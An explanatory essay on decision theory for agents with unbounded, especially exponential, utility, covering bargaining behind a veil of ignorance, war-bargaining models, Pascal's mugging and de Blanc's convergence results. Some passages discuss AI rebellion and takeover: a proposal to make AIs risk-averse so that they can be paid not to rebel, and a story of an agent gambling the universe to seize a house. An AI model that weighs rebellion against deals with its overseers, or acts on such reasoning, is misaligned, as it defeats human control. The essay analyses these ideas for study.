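# Agents with unbounded utilities: Pascalian reasoning, bargaining and aggregation

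## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

In decision theory, an agent has an unbounded utility function if, for any number, some possible outcome is worth more than that number to the agent. When such an agent chooses alone, a remote chance of an enormous payoff can dominate its decisions. A further difficulty arises when several such agents have to divide resources among themselves, or when someone tries to add up what is good for all of them.

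The usual example is an "exponential agent" that cares only about paperclips and gets utility eⁿ − 1 from n of them. One paperclip gives it a utility of about 1.7, ten give about 22,000 and twenty give about 485 million. Suppose that it shares a world with a great many linear agents, whose utility rises by the same amount with each extra unit of resources. If the exponential agent bargains aggressively and wins, its gain can exceed the others' combined losses, even if only one agent in a million is exponential. Anyone who picks policies by their total value then seems bound to pick one that lets the exponential agent take nearly everything. The worry is that this conclusion follows from fairly ordinary tools (expected utility, impartial choice and addition), so careful agents might act on it, and people whose ethics adds up value across individuals might have to approve.

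### The terms

Decision theorists use "utility" in a narrow sense that has nothing to do with pleasure. Take an agent that can rank any two gambles, and whose rankings are consistent in a few ways that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern spelled out in the 1940s. Then there is a way to give every outcome x a number u(x), so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. To find a gamble's expected utility, multiply the number for each outcome by the probability of that outcome and add up the results:

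EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

These numbers are the agent's utility function, which represents its preferences over gambles. The exponential agent has an extreme taste for risk. It would swap ten certain paperclips for any chance of twenty better than about 1 in 22,000, while a linear agent would want a chance better than 1 in 2. The steep curve describes only this willingness to gamble and doesn't imply that the agent feels anything about its twentieth paperclip.

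The numbers also have no natural zero or unit. If u represents an agent's preferences, then so does a·u + b, for any positive a and any b, since neither change affects which of two gambles has the higher expected utility. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way. So the figure of 485 million means nothing by itself, and two agents' preferences don't determine how many of one agent's units equal one of the other's. The argument about the exponential agent requires some way to make that comparison.

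Unbounded utility is different from infinite utility. The exponential agent's utility exceeds any number M once it has slightly more than ln(M + 1) paperclips, so 21 paperclips take it past a billion. But every particular number of paperclips has a finite utility. If a good had infinite utility, a 50% chance of it would have the same expected utility as a certainty of it, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the certainty. The exponential agent can compare gambles with finitely many outcomes by ordinary multiplication and addition, so the example can't be dismissed as a trick with infinity.

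An agent's measure is the weight its kind has in the world or in a prior (the probabilities someone assigns before looking at any evidence). In a finite population, measure can be the kind's share of the population, so a kind that makes up one agent in a million has a measure of 0.000001. When the question covers many possible universes, the weight has to come from a probability distribution over them, and people can disagree about which distribution to use.

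A hawkish policy means demanding most or all of what is at stake and accepting a risk of conflict to get it. The hawk takes nearly everything if the other side gives in, but if both sides are hawkish, both may end up with less than a modest compromise would have brought them. The hawk follows this policy consistently, so other agents can foresee it and adjust, and most of the policy's value to the hawk comes from these adjustments.

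Behind a veil of ignorance, an agent chooses policies without knowing which agent it is. The policies can be conditional, such as "if I turn out to be strong, demand everything; if I turn out to be weak, give way". The philosopher John Rawls made the veil famous, and thought that people behind it would care most about whoever ends up worst off. In the version that matters for the exponential agent, the chooser instead treats its identity as a random draw and picks the policy with the highest expected utility across everyone it might be.

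An updateless agent keeps following the policy that looked best from its prior, whatever it has learned since. Suppose that before a fair coin lands, an agent can agree to pay 1 on heads in return for receiving 10 on tails. The agreement is good beforehand. If the coin lands heads, an ordinary agent with no binding contract would rather keep its money, but an updateless agent pays because paying was part of the best policy. In the same way, a choice made behind a veil of ignorance could still govern agents that know who they are.

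### Five ways to merge

The argument comes from an informal online discussion of how a group of idealised agents could merge into one. It began with five proposals, each meant to fix a fault in the one before.

The simplest merger is an agent that maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …, with weights that the members set by bargaining. The outcome can look lopsided, but it need not be unfair. Suppose two members want cake and their utilities are linear in it. Under equal weights, the merged agent gives all the cake to whichever member takes fewer resources to supply. Before they learn which member that will be, both may expect more cake from this arrangement than from an even split.

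The problem arises when the members have different beliefs. Suppose one puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 80% and the other puts it at 20%. Both would like a deal in which the first gets the whole cake if it rains and the second gets it if it stays dry, since each then expects 0.8 of a cake instead of half. A merged agent with fixed weights and a single compromise belief of 50% sees no advantage in that deal, and may settle on a division that both members consider worse. The merger is then not Pareto-optimal, because another arrangement would be better for every member, judged by their own beliefs.

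The solution is to let bargaining set only the starting weights, which then change according to how well each member predicts events. To respect both sets of beliefs, the merged agent has to maximise the weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, each calculated using that member's own beliefs. In the rain example, if it rains, the first member's interests count in proportion to w₁ × 0.8 and the second's in proportion to w₂ × 0.2. If the starting weights were equal, the first member now has four times the second's influence, because it gave rain four times the probability. In effect, the members have bet influence on the weather, and each considered the bet favourable given its own beliefs.

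This still wastes some opportunities. For example, a paperclip-maximiser might be in a universe where a unit of resources makes one paperclip or ten staples, while a staple-maximiser is in another universe where a unit makes one staple or ten paperclips. If each works for itself, a unit yields one paperclip in the first universe and one staple in the second. If each makes what the other wants, a unit yields ten staples in the first and ten paperclips in the second. They can't exchange messages or goods, so any cooperation, known as acausal trade, has to rest on each one's reasoning about what the other would do. A paperclip-maximiser that has learned which universe it is in, and acts only on that knowledge, sees nothing to gain from making staples. An updateless agent can still follow the policy that looked best before it learned this.

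The third proposal brings this in by requiring each agent in the bargaining to obey the commitments that logically earlier versions of itself would have made. One version is logically earlier than another, whatever their order in time, if it has worked out fewer of the consequences of what it knows. But if an early promise to accept only favourable deals will push the others into giving way, each agent has a motive to make that promise before the others make theirs, which leads to a commitment race.

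The fourth proposal is meant to avoid the race by having agents also obey the commitments they would have made behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew who they were or what they valued. An agent that might turn out to be on either side of a ruinous conflict has good reason to rule it out in advance.

If the veil hides only names, an agent that still knows it is powerful can shape the rules in its own favour. But once the veil also hides the agent's values, beliefs and position in the world, everything depends on the prior with which it weighs the identities it might have. It is hard to see how an agent with no identity and no values could know what its prior is. Experience can't be relied on to correct a bad prior either. An anti-Laplacian agent, which takes every sunrise as evidence that the next is less likely, moves further from the truth the more it observes. An updateless agent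 is in an even worse position, because it keeps judging its policies by the prior after the evidence has come in.

The last of the five proposals is about coordination. Commitments of this kind help only if other agents find them credible, so agents behind the veil should pick a Schelling prior. This is a prior that separate minds could converge on without communicating, as two people who lose each other in a strange town might both head for the main station. It should be easy for many kinds of mind to reason about, and everyone should be able to see that nobody chose it to suit themselves. This gives agents a reason to adopt a common prior, but it may not answer the earlier puzzle, because a prior that many agents can coordinate on need not be correct or be any particular agent's own. The proposer also accepted that the resulting ideal agent would be impossible to compute.

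### The reply about powerful agents

One participant gave two reasons for doubting that a veil would solve the problem of commitment races in general. The participant said it might still mostly solve the problem in the multiverse that actually exists, but had intuitions both for and against this.

Suppose that most minds find five different priors about equally natural. If all agents adopted the same one, they could avoid catastrophic conflict. But the five lead to different outcomes, and under one of them, one agent does slightly better and another slightly worse. The agent that does better can commit early to accepting only that prior, and this is rational if it expects the others to go along. Agents are then racing to commit again, this time over which prior to use behind the veil of ignorance. The critic concluded that there is no general solution on paper. Whether agents would coordinate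 depends on which agents exist and what priors they have.

This first reason is about agents failing to agree on a veil. The other reason applies even when they do agree, and it is where the exponential agent comes in. Let the veil allow two possibilities: the chooser will turn out to be a powerful agent with probability ε, or a weak one with probability 1 − ε. A hawkish policy brings the powerful agent a gain of G and costs the weak one L. Someone who maximises expected utility behind this veil will commit to the hawkish policy whenever

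εG > (1 − ε)L.

If ε is one in a million and L is 1, the gain has to be at least a million or so. A linear agent would need a great many more paperclips to gain that much. An exponential agent that already has ten paperclips would need only four more, since going from ten to fourteen is worth about 1.18 million units to it. This assumes that one of its units is worth one of the weak agent's, which the agents' preferences don't determine. The critic thought that a large enough pool of possible agents would probably include some powerful ones with utilities this odd, and that the chance of being one of them would make hawkish commitments a good bet for everyone behind the veil.

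The proposer replied that if the gains to the powerful really do outweigh the losses to the weak, the hawkish policy is simply optimal, and it is hard to say what has gone wrong. This reply has considerable merit. A commitment race is bad by the standards of the agents in it, because they destroy things they all wanted. That need not happen here. If every agent follows the policy it would have chosen behind the veil, the weak agents give way without a fight and the powerful one gets its paperclips. Even an agent that complains afterwards would have accepted the gamble beforehand.

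The critic replied that some agents probably stand to gain arbitrarily much from being hawkish without being correspondingly rare, such as an agent whose utility is exponential in paperclips. The critic cared only about happy people, and valued them at most linearly in their number. By those values, a world in which the critic turns every available resource into paperclips is not at all optimal. A preference utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences in total, might have to endorse such a world if willing to accept enough unwelcome conclusions.

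By this point the two were using "optimal" to mean different things. The proposer meant the policy with the highest expected utility behind the veil, where the chooser doesn't know its own values, among other things. The critic meant the best outcome according to the values the critic already had and did not intend to set aside. Both could be right, in which case the open question is whether someone with ordinary values has any reason to follow the policy chosen behind the veil.

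### The argument as premises

The exchange takes up only a few paragraphs, and neither side set the argument out in full. Written as a list, it goes like this:

1. Some agents gain without limit from hawkish policies. For any number, there is a possible agent, in a possible situation, that gains more than that number by demanding most of what is at stake.
2. The measure of these agents is not correspondingly small.
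3. It makes sense to compare different agents' utilities and to add them up, with each agent's measure as its weight.
4. Agents should choose their policies behind a veil of ignorance, and should choose the policy with the highest sum of this kind.
5. So the policy that they choose favours these agents, at the expense of the rest.

People have written about each part at length, mostly before the exchange, and have worked through the difficulties without this particular agent in mind.

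The claim about unlimited gains is partly about preferences and partly about bargaining. It is hard to deny that an agent could have exponential preferences, since the definition of a utility function does not rule them out. But the agent gains nothing from these preferences unless a hawkish demand gets it more paperclips, and that depends on how the others respond.

The claim about measure depends on how quickly the measure of such agents shrinks as their gain grows. If the measure at least halved every time the gain doubled, the product of the two would never grow. The critic thought this unlikely. Pascal's mugging similarly depends on how quickly probability shrinks as the stake grows. In that puzzle, a stranger with an absurd story promises a payoff large enough to make up for the absurdity.

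Adding utilities requires a common scale, and the sum depends on the scale chosen. Multiplying the exponential agent's utilities by a billionth leaves its preferences unchanged, but it shrinks the gain from moving from ten to fourteen paperclips from 1.18 million units to about a thousandth of a unit. A one-in-a-million chance of that gain no longer comes close to justifying a loss of 1 unit to the weak agent.

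The premise about the veil combines two ideas that a person could accept separately. The first is that agents should choose as if they did not know who they were. David Gauthier, who like Rawls based morality on what agents would agree to, rejected this. His bargainers know who they are and accept limits on what they do because they benefit from an agreement. The second idea is that the chooser behind the veil should maximise a sum. Rawls accepted the veil but rejected maximising a sum, and his concern for the worst off would protect the weak agent no matter how much the powerful one stood to gain.

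Besides the four premises, the conclusion requires that the losses stay small. They do in the paperclip example because everyone on the losing side has linear or nearly linear utility. If the weak agents also had exponential utilities, their losses could grow as fast as the strong agents' gains, and the sum might favour either side. So the argument requires the agents with steep utilities to be mostly the ones in a position to take from others.

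If the numbered steps are sound, they show which policy agents would choose under certain conditions. Saying that anyone ought to help carry out the policy, or be glad when it succeeds, is a further claim. The proposer comes close to making that claim by using the word "optimal", and the critic refused to accept it.

The refusal doesn't require giving up on adding value across individuals. In a comment on a different argument, DiGiovanni objected to defining utilitarians as people who want to satisfy everyone's goals. That definition fits some preference utilitarians, but the word more often refers to a view that adds up welfare, and satisfying someone's goals doesn't always improve their welfare. If someone kicks a puppy and a dog-lover never hears of it, the kick frustrates one of the dog-lover's goals but, on many reasonable accounts, doesn't change the dog-lover's welfare. DiGiovanni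 would be very surprised if most utilitarians felt a duty to make paperclips, even in a world where almost every agent wanted them. A utilitarian who adds up welfare can accept that the exponential agent's utility is arbitrarily large and still ask how well its life is going. The harder case is an agent whose welfare, and not just its utility, grows exponentially with the number of paperclips.

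## Why would an agent with exponential utility refuse to share?

The first premise is that some agents gain without limit by demanding most of what is at stake. How much they gain depends on what they would settle for, which we can work out from a small case. Suppose an exponential agent and one other party have to divide resources that could make R paperclips. If they can't agree, they fight, and the winner takes everything. We assume for now that the fight destroys nothing.

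### The refusal threshold

With all R paperclips, the agent has a utility of e^R − 1. Giving up one paperclip divides e^R by e, about 2.72, so the agent loses about 63% of its utility. Most people would suggest an even split, but to this agent that is almost as bad as getting none. Half the paperclips give it about one part in 22,000 of the utility of having them all if R is 20, and about one part in 5 × 10²¹ if R is 100.

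Now let p be the probability that the agent would win a fight. Fighting has an expected utility of p(e^R − 1), since losing leaves the agent with nothing. A certain share of s paperclips has a utility of e^s − 1. So the agent accepts the share only if

e^s − 1 ≥ p(e^R − 1),

and solving for s gives

s ≥ ln(1 + p(e^R − 1)) ≈ R − ln(1/p).

The agent will therefore concede at most about ln(1/p) paperclips for a guaranteed share, where p is its chance of winning everything if it refuses. Logarithms grow very slowly, so this is a small number even when the agent is almost sure to lose. At even odds, it concedes up to 0.7 of a paperclip. If its chance of winning is one in a million, it concedes up to 14. If its chance is 10⁻⁵⁰, roughly the chance of tossing 166 heads in a row, it concedes up to 115.

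None of these concessions depends on R, so the agent demands a larger share as the stakes rise. With a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of winning, it holds out for about 88% of 1,000 paperclips and 99.99% of a million. The approximation breaks down when R is smaller than ln(1/p). With the same odds and only 20 paperclips at stake, the agent would settle for a tiny fraction of one paperclip. But the premise only requires the agent to hold out for nearly everything in some situation, and it does so whenever R is large enough.

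Mako Yass (2024), in *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, describes an agent of this type, whose utility doubles with each extra unit of resources. It has taken over everything within reach except one townhouse, whose owner has wired very good burglar alarms to a bomb that would destroy the accessible universe. The agent's best plan for seizing the house has a one in eighty billion chance of working, and if the plan fails the agent loses everything. It attacks anyway, because the house would double its utility hundreds of billions of times, and about 36 doublings are enough to offset those odds. Yass concludes that such agents are hard to trade with, because they will accept any risk of ruin for a tiny chance at slightly more resources.

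### Agents with other curves

A linear agent in the same position values the fight at pR paperclips, so it settles for any certain share above that. Economists call it risk-neutral because it is indifferent between a gamble and getting the average payoff for certain. The exponential agent is risk-seeking and wants more than the average before it will give up the gamble. A risk-averse agent will accept less than the average to be sure of getting something.

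An agent's certainty equivalent for a gamble is the sure amount it considers exactly as good as the gamble. To measure this, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, gave language models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount from 5 to 15. GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of about 7.6 tokens, which is risk-averse, and GPT-5.6 had one of about 9.5, which they count as risk-neutral. An agent with exponential utility in tokens would have a certainty equivalent of 19.3, so it would have picked the gamble every time. They tested only even odds, though, and a model's choices there may not tell us much about how it would treat a tiny chance of an enormous prize.

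At the other extreme from the exponential agent is one whose utility levels off. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to have roughly this kind of utility, so that people could pay a system with bad goals not to rebel. In the running example, an AI with wealth of w dollars has utility

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

This never quite reaches 1, and $1,000 already brings the AI within a hundredth of one percent of it. Suppose that the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe and otherwise leaves it with nothing. Suppose too that it trusts people only slightly, and puts the chance that they will really pay what they promise at 51%. It prefers an offer of x dollars to rebellion when

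0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which works out as x > 100 × ln 51, or about $393.2. Forethought rounds this up to $394. A linear agent with the same beliefs would want more than 98% of the universe, or a little over half if it trusted the promise completely. The exponential agent would want everything except about a fiftieth of a paperclip.

It is less clear that anyone could reliably produce such an agent. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports some success in making language models risk-averse, but does not establish whether the models' preferences are coherent enough for anyone to buy their cooperation.

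To compare the three agents, we set R at 1,000 paperclips and assume each faces the same fight. The bounded agent has the utility function from the dollar example, with paperclips in place of dollars.

| Chance of winning the fight | Least the exponential agent accepts | Least the linear agent accepts | Least the bounded agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 999.3 | 500 | 69.3 |
| 1 in a million | 986.2 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
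| 10⁻⁵⁰ | 884.9 | 10⁻⁴⁷ | 10⁻⁴⁸ |

The exponential agent refuses to share because of how its utility curve bends over the range in dispute, not because its utilities are huge. Rescaling an agent's utilities doesn't change its preferences, so it doesn't change the threshold. An agent with utility 10¹⁰⁰ × n assigns far higher utility to small piles of paperclips than the exponential agent does, but it still settles for pR. Unbounded utility doesn't make an agent hawkish either. The square root of n grows without limit, but an agent with that utility function settles for p²R, which is a quarter of the resources at even odds. Conversely, an agent whose utility follows eⁿ − 1 up to R and then stays flat has bounded utility, but it would bargain over these R paperclips exactly as hard as the exponential agent does.

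Whether an AI's utility is bounded affects how small an offer it would accept. Forethought points out that if its utility has no upper limit, then for any offer and any chance of a successful rebellion, some prize would be big enough to make it rebel. The square-root agent is risk-averse, but a quarter of the universe is still a large share to give it.

It can also be hard to tell from small gambles which curve an agent has. Forethought gives the example of an agent with a coefficient of 0.000001 in place of 0.01. It treats a gamble over $2,000 almost exactly as a linear agent would, yet it would prefer a promise of about $3.9 million to its even chance at the universe. An agent with the opposite curve, e^(0.000001n) − 1, can also look much like a linear agent when the stakes are small. It would accept just over 500 paperclips in place of an even chance of 1,000, but with a billion paperclips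 at stake, it would demand 99.93% of them in place of an even chance of them all.

### Drawing lots

So far the exponential agent has turned down certain shares. It might feel quite differently about a chance of the whole.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why states fight when both sides know beforehand that fighting will be costly. In one example, two players must agree how to split $100. Either can start a war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole $100. If both are risk-neutral, war is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, if one side would win with probability p, and the two sides' costs are c₁ and c₂ as fractions of the prize, both prefer any settlement that gives the first side between p − c₁ and p + c₂ of the prize to war. Risk aversion widens this range.

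This result assumes that neither side is risk-seeking. Roughly, each has to like half the prize for certain at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon thought this was a safe assumption about political leaders. A risk-seeking leader would keep taking bets, like a compulsive gambler, until the state was gone, and Fearon doubted that many leaders had been like that, with Hitler as a possible exception.

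The exponential agent is an exception by construction. Suppose it is one side of the $100 dispute and its utility from n dollars is eⁿ − 1. War leaves it with either $80 or a loss of $20, and it values that gamble as highly as a certain $79.31. Its linear opponent still wants at least $30. Together they need $109.31, which is more than the $100 available, so no split will prevent war.

Fearon also assumed that the sides could divide the prize as finely as they liked. Some prizes don't seem to allow this, such as the Spanish throne, which only one prince can hold. But Fearon didn't think that indivisible prizes explained many wars, because the sides could pay each other compensation, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, for instance, apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Paperclips are easy to divide, but an agent with exponential utility values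 any share well short of the whole so little that they might as well be indivisible, so drawing lots should help here too.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalized this point. A war is in effect a lottery that destroys part of the prize. If one side wins the prize with probability p and fighting destroys a fraction d of its value, that side expects p(1 − d) from war. A peaceful lottery with the same odds gives it p, and the other side gains too. Powell concluded that some settlement better than war always exists, even when the prize is indivisible or the sides are risk-seeking.

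In the $100 dispute, the players could toss a coin for the whole sum. The linear player would then expect $50 instead of $30, and the exponential agent would value the toss as highly as a certain $99.31, up from $79.31.

The agent would accept much worse odds than a coin toss to avoid the war. Each dollar the war costs divides its utility by e, so a $20 cost is as bad for it as cutting its chance of winning by a factor of e²⁰, or 485 million. It would rather have a one-in-900-million chance of the full $100 than fight this war at even odds. If a fight would destroy D paperclips' worth of resources, the certain share the agent demands falls to about R − D − ln(1/p), and it prefers any draw for all the resources to fighting if the draw gives it a better chance than about p × e^(−D).

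A reader of Yass's post made much the same point about humanity's position, arguing that such an agent should prefer a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of getting the whole universe unopposed to a war in which people destroy a single kilogram of it. If a paperclip weighs a gram, a loss of about 115 grams would be enough to make the gamble better. The same reader rewrote the ending of the townhouse story so that the owner offers a random draw. The agent gets the house one time in seven billion, and otherwise switches itself off and hands back the world. The agent should agree, because its own plan offers worse odds. The reader suggested that the owner may have been the unreasonable one.

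Two agents with exponential utility would gamble even without the threat of a fight. If each has ten paperclips, tossing a coin for all twenty multiplies each agent's expected utility by about 11,000.

Agents with different utility curves can also gain by trading across circumstances, without flipping a coin. In another of Yass's stories, two friends have an even chance of both ending up with 10 gold pieces or both with 40. One is risk-averse and the other is risk-seeking. They agree that the risk-seeking friend will give the other 5 pieces if they both end up with 10, and will receive 5 if they both end up with 40. The risk-averse friend then has 15 or 35, and the risk-seeking friend has 5 or 45. Each still averages 25 but prefers the new spread. If the risk-seeking friend's utility were exponential, the pact would multiply their expected utility by nearly 150.

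The refusal to share is therefore narrower than it first looks, but this may not help a risk-averse neighbour much. A linear agent loses nothing by accepting a draw in place of a certain share with the same average, but a person who mostly wants to be sure of keeping a modest amount loses a great deal. The draw is better for that person than a war with the same odds, but it can still leave them with nothing. Unlike a linear agent, the exponential agent won't agree to a trade that removes this risk.

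### When a draw won't hold

Tossing a coin for the $100 avoids a war only if the loser accepts the result. If the exponential agent loses the toss, it has nothing, while a war would still give it an even chance of the money, so it attacks. Its overall chance of ending up with the prize is then three in four. The linear player can foresee this. Even if the linear player would honour a loss, agreeing to the toss is worth only $15 to it on average, while fighting straight away is worth $30. It therefore fights, although both players would have preferred a toss they could rely on.

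Powell argued that this is the real obstacle to peace in such cases, and compared it to a contract dispute between two firms. The firms can save legal fees by going to arbitration, but only if the loser can't then go to court. States usually have no court above them, but a stronger third party could enforce the result of the draw, or the players could give up their weapons beforehand. It would also help if the players were updateless, since an updateless agent honors a bet it has lost if the bet was worth making. But its opponent has to know that it is updateless, and another reader of Yass's post noted that the sides might be willing to keep the bargain but unable to prove it.

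Enforcement also has to be much stricter than with a loser who has linear utility. A linear agent with a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of overturning the result would give up that chance for practically nothing. To an exponential agent with 1,000 paperclips at stake, the same chance is worth as much as 885 paperclips for certain. If the winner leaves it any chance of overturning the result, it will probably try.

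The players also need to agree on the odds. Fearon showed that disagreement can easily prevent a settlement. If both players in the $100 dispute are sure they would win, each values war at $80 and no split can satisfy them. Each side may know things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate. Disagreement matters less with an exponential agent when war is expensive, because the agent will accept very long odds in a random draw to avoid the expense. It still matters a lot when a fight would destroy almost nothing. In that case, if each side puts its own chance of winning at 60%, no draw can give both of them what they expect to get by fighting.

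Even when a draw is perfectly enforced, an agent can be hawkish about its odds. In the $100 dispute, the exponential agent prefers a draw to war if its chance of winning the draw is better than about one in 970 million, and the linear player prefers a draw if the agent's chance is below 70%. Choosing a point between these limits requires a theory of bargaining, such as the Nash bargaining solution. But if the agent can convince its opponent in advance that it will fight unless it gets a 69% chance, the linear player would still rather accept than fight. The agent's expected utility is then more than 600 million times what it would get from the least favourable draw it would accept, and with a large enough prize, the difference between the two exceeds any given number. So the first premise still holds despite the reply about lotteries, provided that the other side gives way.

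## Can the gains outgrow the agent's small measure?

An exponential agent that wins nearly everything gains an enormous amount, but such agents may be very rare. The second premise is that they aren't rare enough for this to matter. Suppose they have a measure of 10⁻³⁰, roughly the chance of tossing 100 heads in a row. With n paperclips at stake, their gain weighted by their measure is

10⁻³⁰ × (eⁿ − 1).

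At 70 paperclips this is more than one unit, and at 100 it is about 2.7 × 10¹³. In general, about ln(1/m) paperclips make up for a measure of m. The same logarithm limits what the agent will concede in a negotiation. These units are on the exponential agent's own scale, and comparing them with anyone else's is a separate problem.

No fixed measure can keep the product bounded if the stakes can grow without limit. The measure would have to shrink by a factor of at least e for every extra paperclip. Most of the writing on whether a weight can shrink that fast is about probabilities, and much of it began with the puzzle known as Pascal's mugging.

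### The mugger's offer

In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes in it, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still. The threat is absurdly improbable, but not improbable enough to offset the number of victims. The expected number of deaths is therefore vast, so an agent that maximises expected utility and cares about each death equally seems bound to pay.

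Pascal's mugging is named after Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs anything a person gives up on earth by believing in God. Critics of the wager can answer that many gods with conflicting demands are possible, and that infinite rewards are all the same size and so cancel out. Because the mugger's stakes are finite, Yudkowsky argued, opposite possibilities would have to balance exactly to cancel out. With stakes this large, even a minute difference in their probabilities would determine which choice has the higher expected utility.

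*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) retells the story as a dialogue with smaller numbers. Pascal values happy days of life, counts 2,000 of them as twice as good as 1,000, and considers the 10 livres in his wallet worth one such day. The mugger asks how likely it is that he has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for the wallet. The offer is worth 100 days in expectation, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

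In Bostrom's version, Pascal names a single probability before he hears the promise, which makes the mugger's task easier. Pascal could have insisted that bigger promises are less credible. Yudkowsky's version allows for this, but the puzzle remains because, on a standard account of how probabilities ought to work, credibility falls too slowly to offset the growth in the promised payoff.

The exchange about the exponential agent links to Kokotajlo's series *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities* (2018), which describes an option like this as having a funnel-shaped profile. The funnel appears in a plot of an action's possible outcomes from most to least likely, with height showing utility. If the utilities spread out faster than the probabilities fall, the plot widens and the least likely outcomes dominate the total expected utility. Kokotajlo thinks this picture immediately rules out about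 85% of the solutions people usually suggest. For instance, the reply that this particular mugger is probably lying deals with only one point in the funnel.

An exponential agent is much easier to rob than Pascal. Suppose the mugger asks it for one paperclip and promises to bring n tomorrow, and the agent gives this the same one-in-10-quadrillion chance. It should accept if

10⁻¹⁶ × (eⁿ − 1) > e − 1,

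which is true for any promise of 38 paperclips or more, no matter how many the agent already has. The mugger doesn't need to claim any magic powers, since an ordinary box of paperclips would do.

### Why complexity doesn't keep up

The standard account is a formal version of Occam's razor. It measures a hypothesis by the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that specifies it, called its Kolmogorov complexity. Each extra bit halves the prior probability, so a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts at about one in a million. But a short program can produce a gigantic number. A program a few lines long can specify 3↑↑↑3, which has more digits than the observable universe has atoms.

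*Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) works out how large a promise must be to cause a problem. If the mugger offers to save a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰), one can reply that a being with such powers would take more than 332 bits to specify, which puts the probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If the mugger offers a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of a googol), the same reply would require a description about a googol bits long, and nobody could seriously believe that the story is that complicated. In general, it takes two exponentiations to outgrow a penalty that is exponential in the length of the description. Yudkowsky therefore thought that Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁸ days was too small to show the problem, and was willing to put the chance that a random person has such powers below one in 10¹⁸.

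Because the exponential agent's utility function supplies one of the two exponentiations, a promise of a googol paperclips is as troublesome for this agent as a promise of a googolplex of lives is for someone who values lives linearly. The problem arises even when the number has no unusually short description. Writing out a whole number n takes about log₂n bits, plus roughly 2·log₂(log₂n) more to mark where it ends. The penalty for size alone therefore leaves n with a probability of at least about 1/(n(log₂n)²), up to a constant factor. For 100 paperclips, that is around one in 4,400, while the utility is 2.7 × 10⁴³.

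### De Blanc's theorem

The trouble with complexity priors extends well beyond exponential utility. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007), an agent chooses a whole number as its action, and the environment returns a whole number as the result. The agent has tried finitely many actions, and it gives positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far. These probabilities can fall very steeply, as long as they stay above some positive computable function, as they do under the usual complexity priors. The agent's utility function is computable and unbounded.

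The proof compares the growth of two sequences. For an input that the agent hasn't tried, let B(x) be the largest output that any computer program numbered up to x gives, ignoring programs that never finish. No computable function can stay above B from some point on. If one did, adding a large enough constant to it would give a computable function F that is greater than B everywhere. But by the recursion theorem, some program outputs F(p) for every input, where p is that program's own number. B(p) is therefore at least F(p), which contradicts F being greater than B everywhere.

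We can then build a hypothesis from each program that finishes. Take an environment that matches everything the agent has observed and, for any new input, returns the first result whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the program's output. Such a result always exists because the utility function is unbounded, and a computer can find it because the function is computable. So this environment is one of the agent's hypotheses, and we can compute a lower bound on its probability.

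Now let q(x) be 1 divided by the lowest of these minimums among the programs up to number x. This function is computable, so B exceeds q infinitely often. Whenever B exceeds q, the agent has a hypothesis whose utility is at least 1 divided by its probability, so its term in the expected-utility sum is at least 1. Negative utilities work the same way, with terms of −1 or lower. A sum with infinitely many terms this large can't converge. Bounded utilities always give a convergent sum, so under these priors a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

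This strong result doesn't favour the exponential agent over the other agents, because the proof doesn't depend on how steep the utility curve is. It applies equally to a linear agent, or to one whose utility is the logarithm of its paperclips. For the exponential agent, whose utility is never negative, every untried action has infinite expected utility, so it has no reason to prefer one untried action to another. The same is true of the linear agents. The second premise requires a large gain on one side and a smaller loss on the other, but the theorem leaves no finite totals to compare.

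*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and receives an observation after each action. If the agent's utility is unbounded above in a way that a computer can verify, the expected utility of any policy is either undefined or infinite. If the utility is also unbounded below, the expected utility of any policy is undefined.

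The extension assumes that the agent's utility depends only on what it perceives. De Blanc called this perhaps the most questionable assumption in the paper, comparing it to caring about one's perception of one's family and not about the family. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that wants real paperclips, including ones it will never see, and such an agent's expected utilities may or may not be finite. Agents that care only about perceptions could also avoid the theorem's conclusion by ignoring some computable environments or having an uncomputable utility function. For example, if an agent valued each sequence of perceptions at its Kolmogorov complexity, its utility would be unbounded but every policy would have a finite expected utility. De Blanc thought a bounded utility function might be the simplest solution.

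### Priors that shrink faster

Some simpler priors do give an exponential agent infinite expected utility while a linear agent's stays finite. Suppose the probability of n paperclips is 1/2 for one, 1/4 for two, and keeps halving with each extra one. The linear agent expects two paperclips. For the exponential agent, ignoring the 1 subtracted in its utility function, the terms of the sum are (e/2)ⁿ. Each is about 36% larger than the one before, so the total is infinite.

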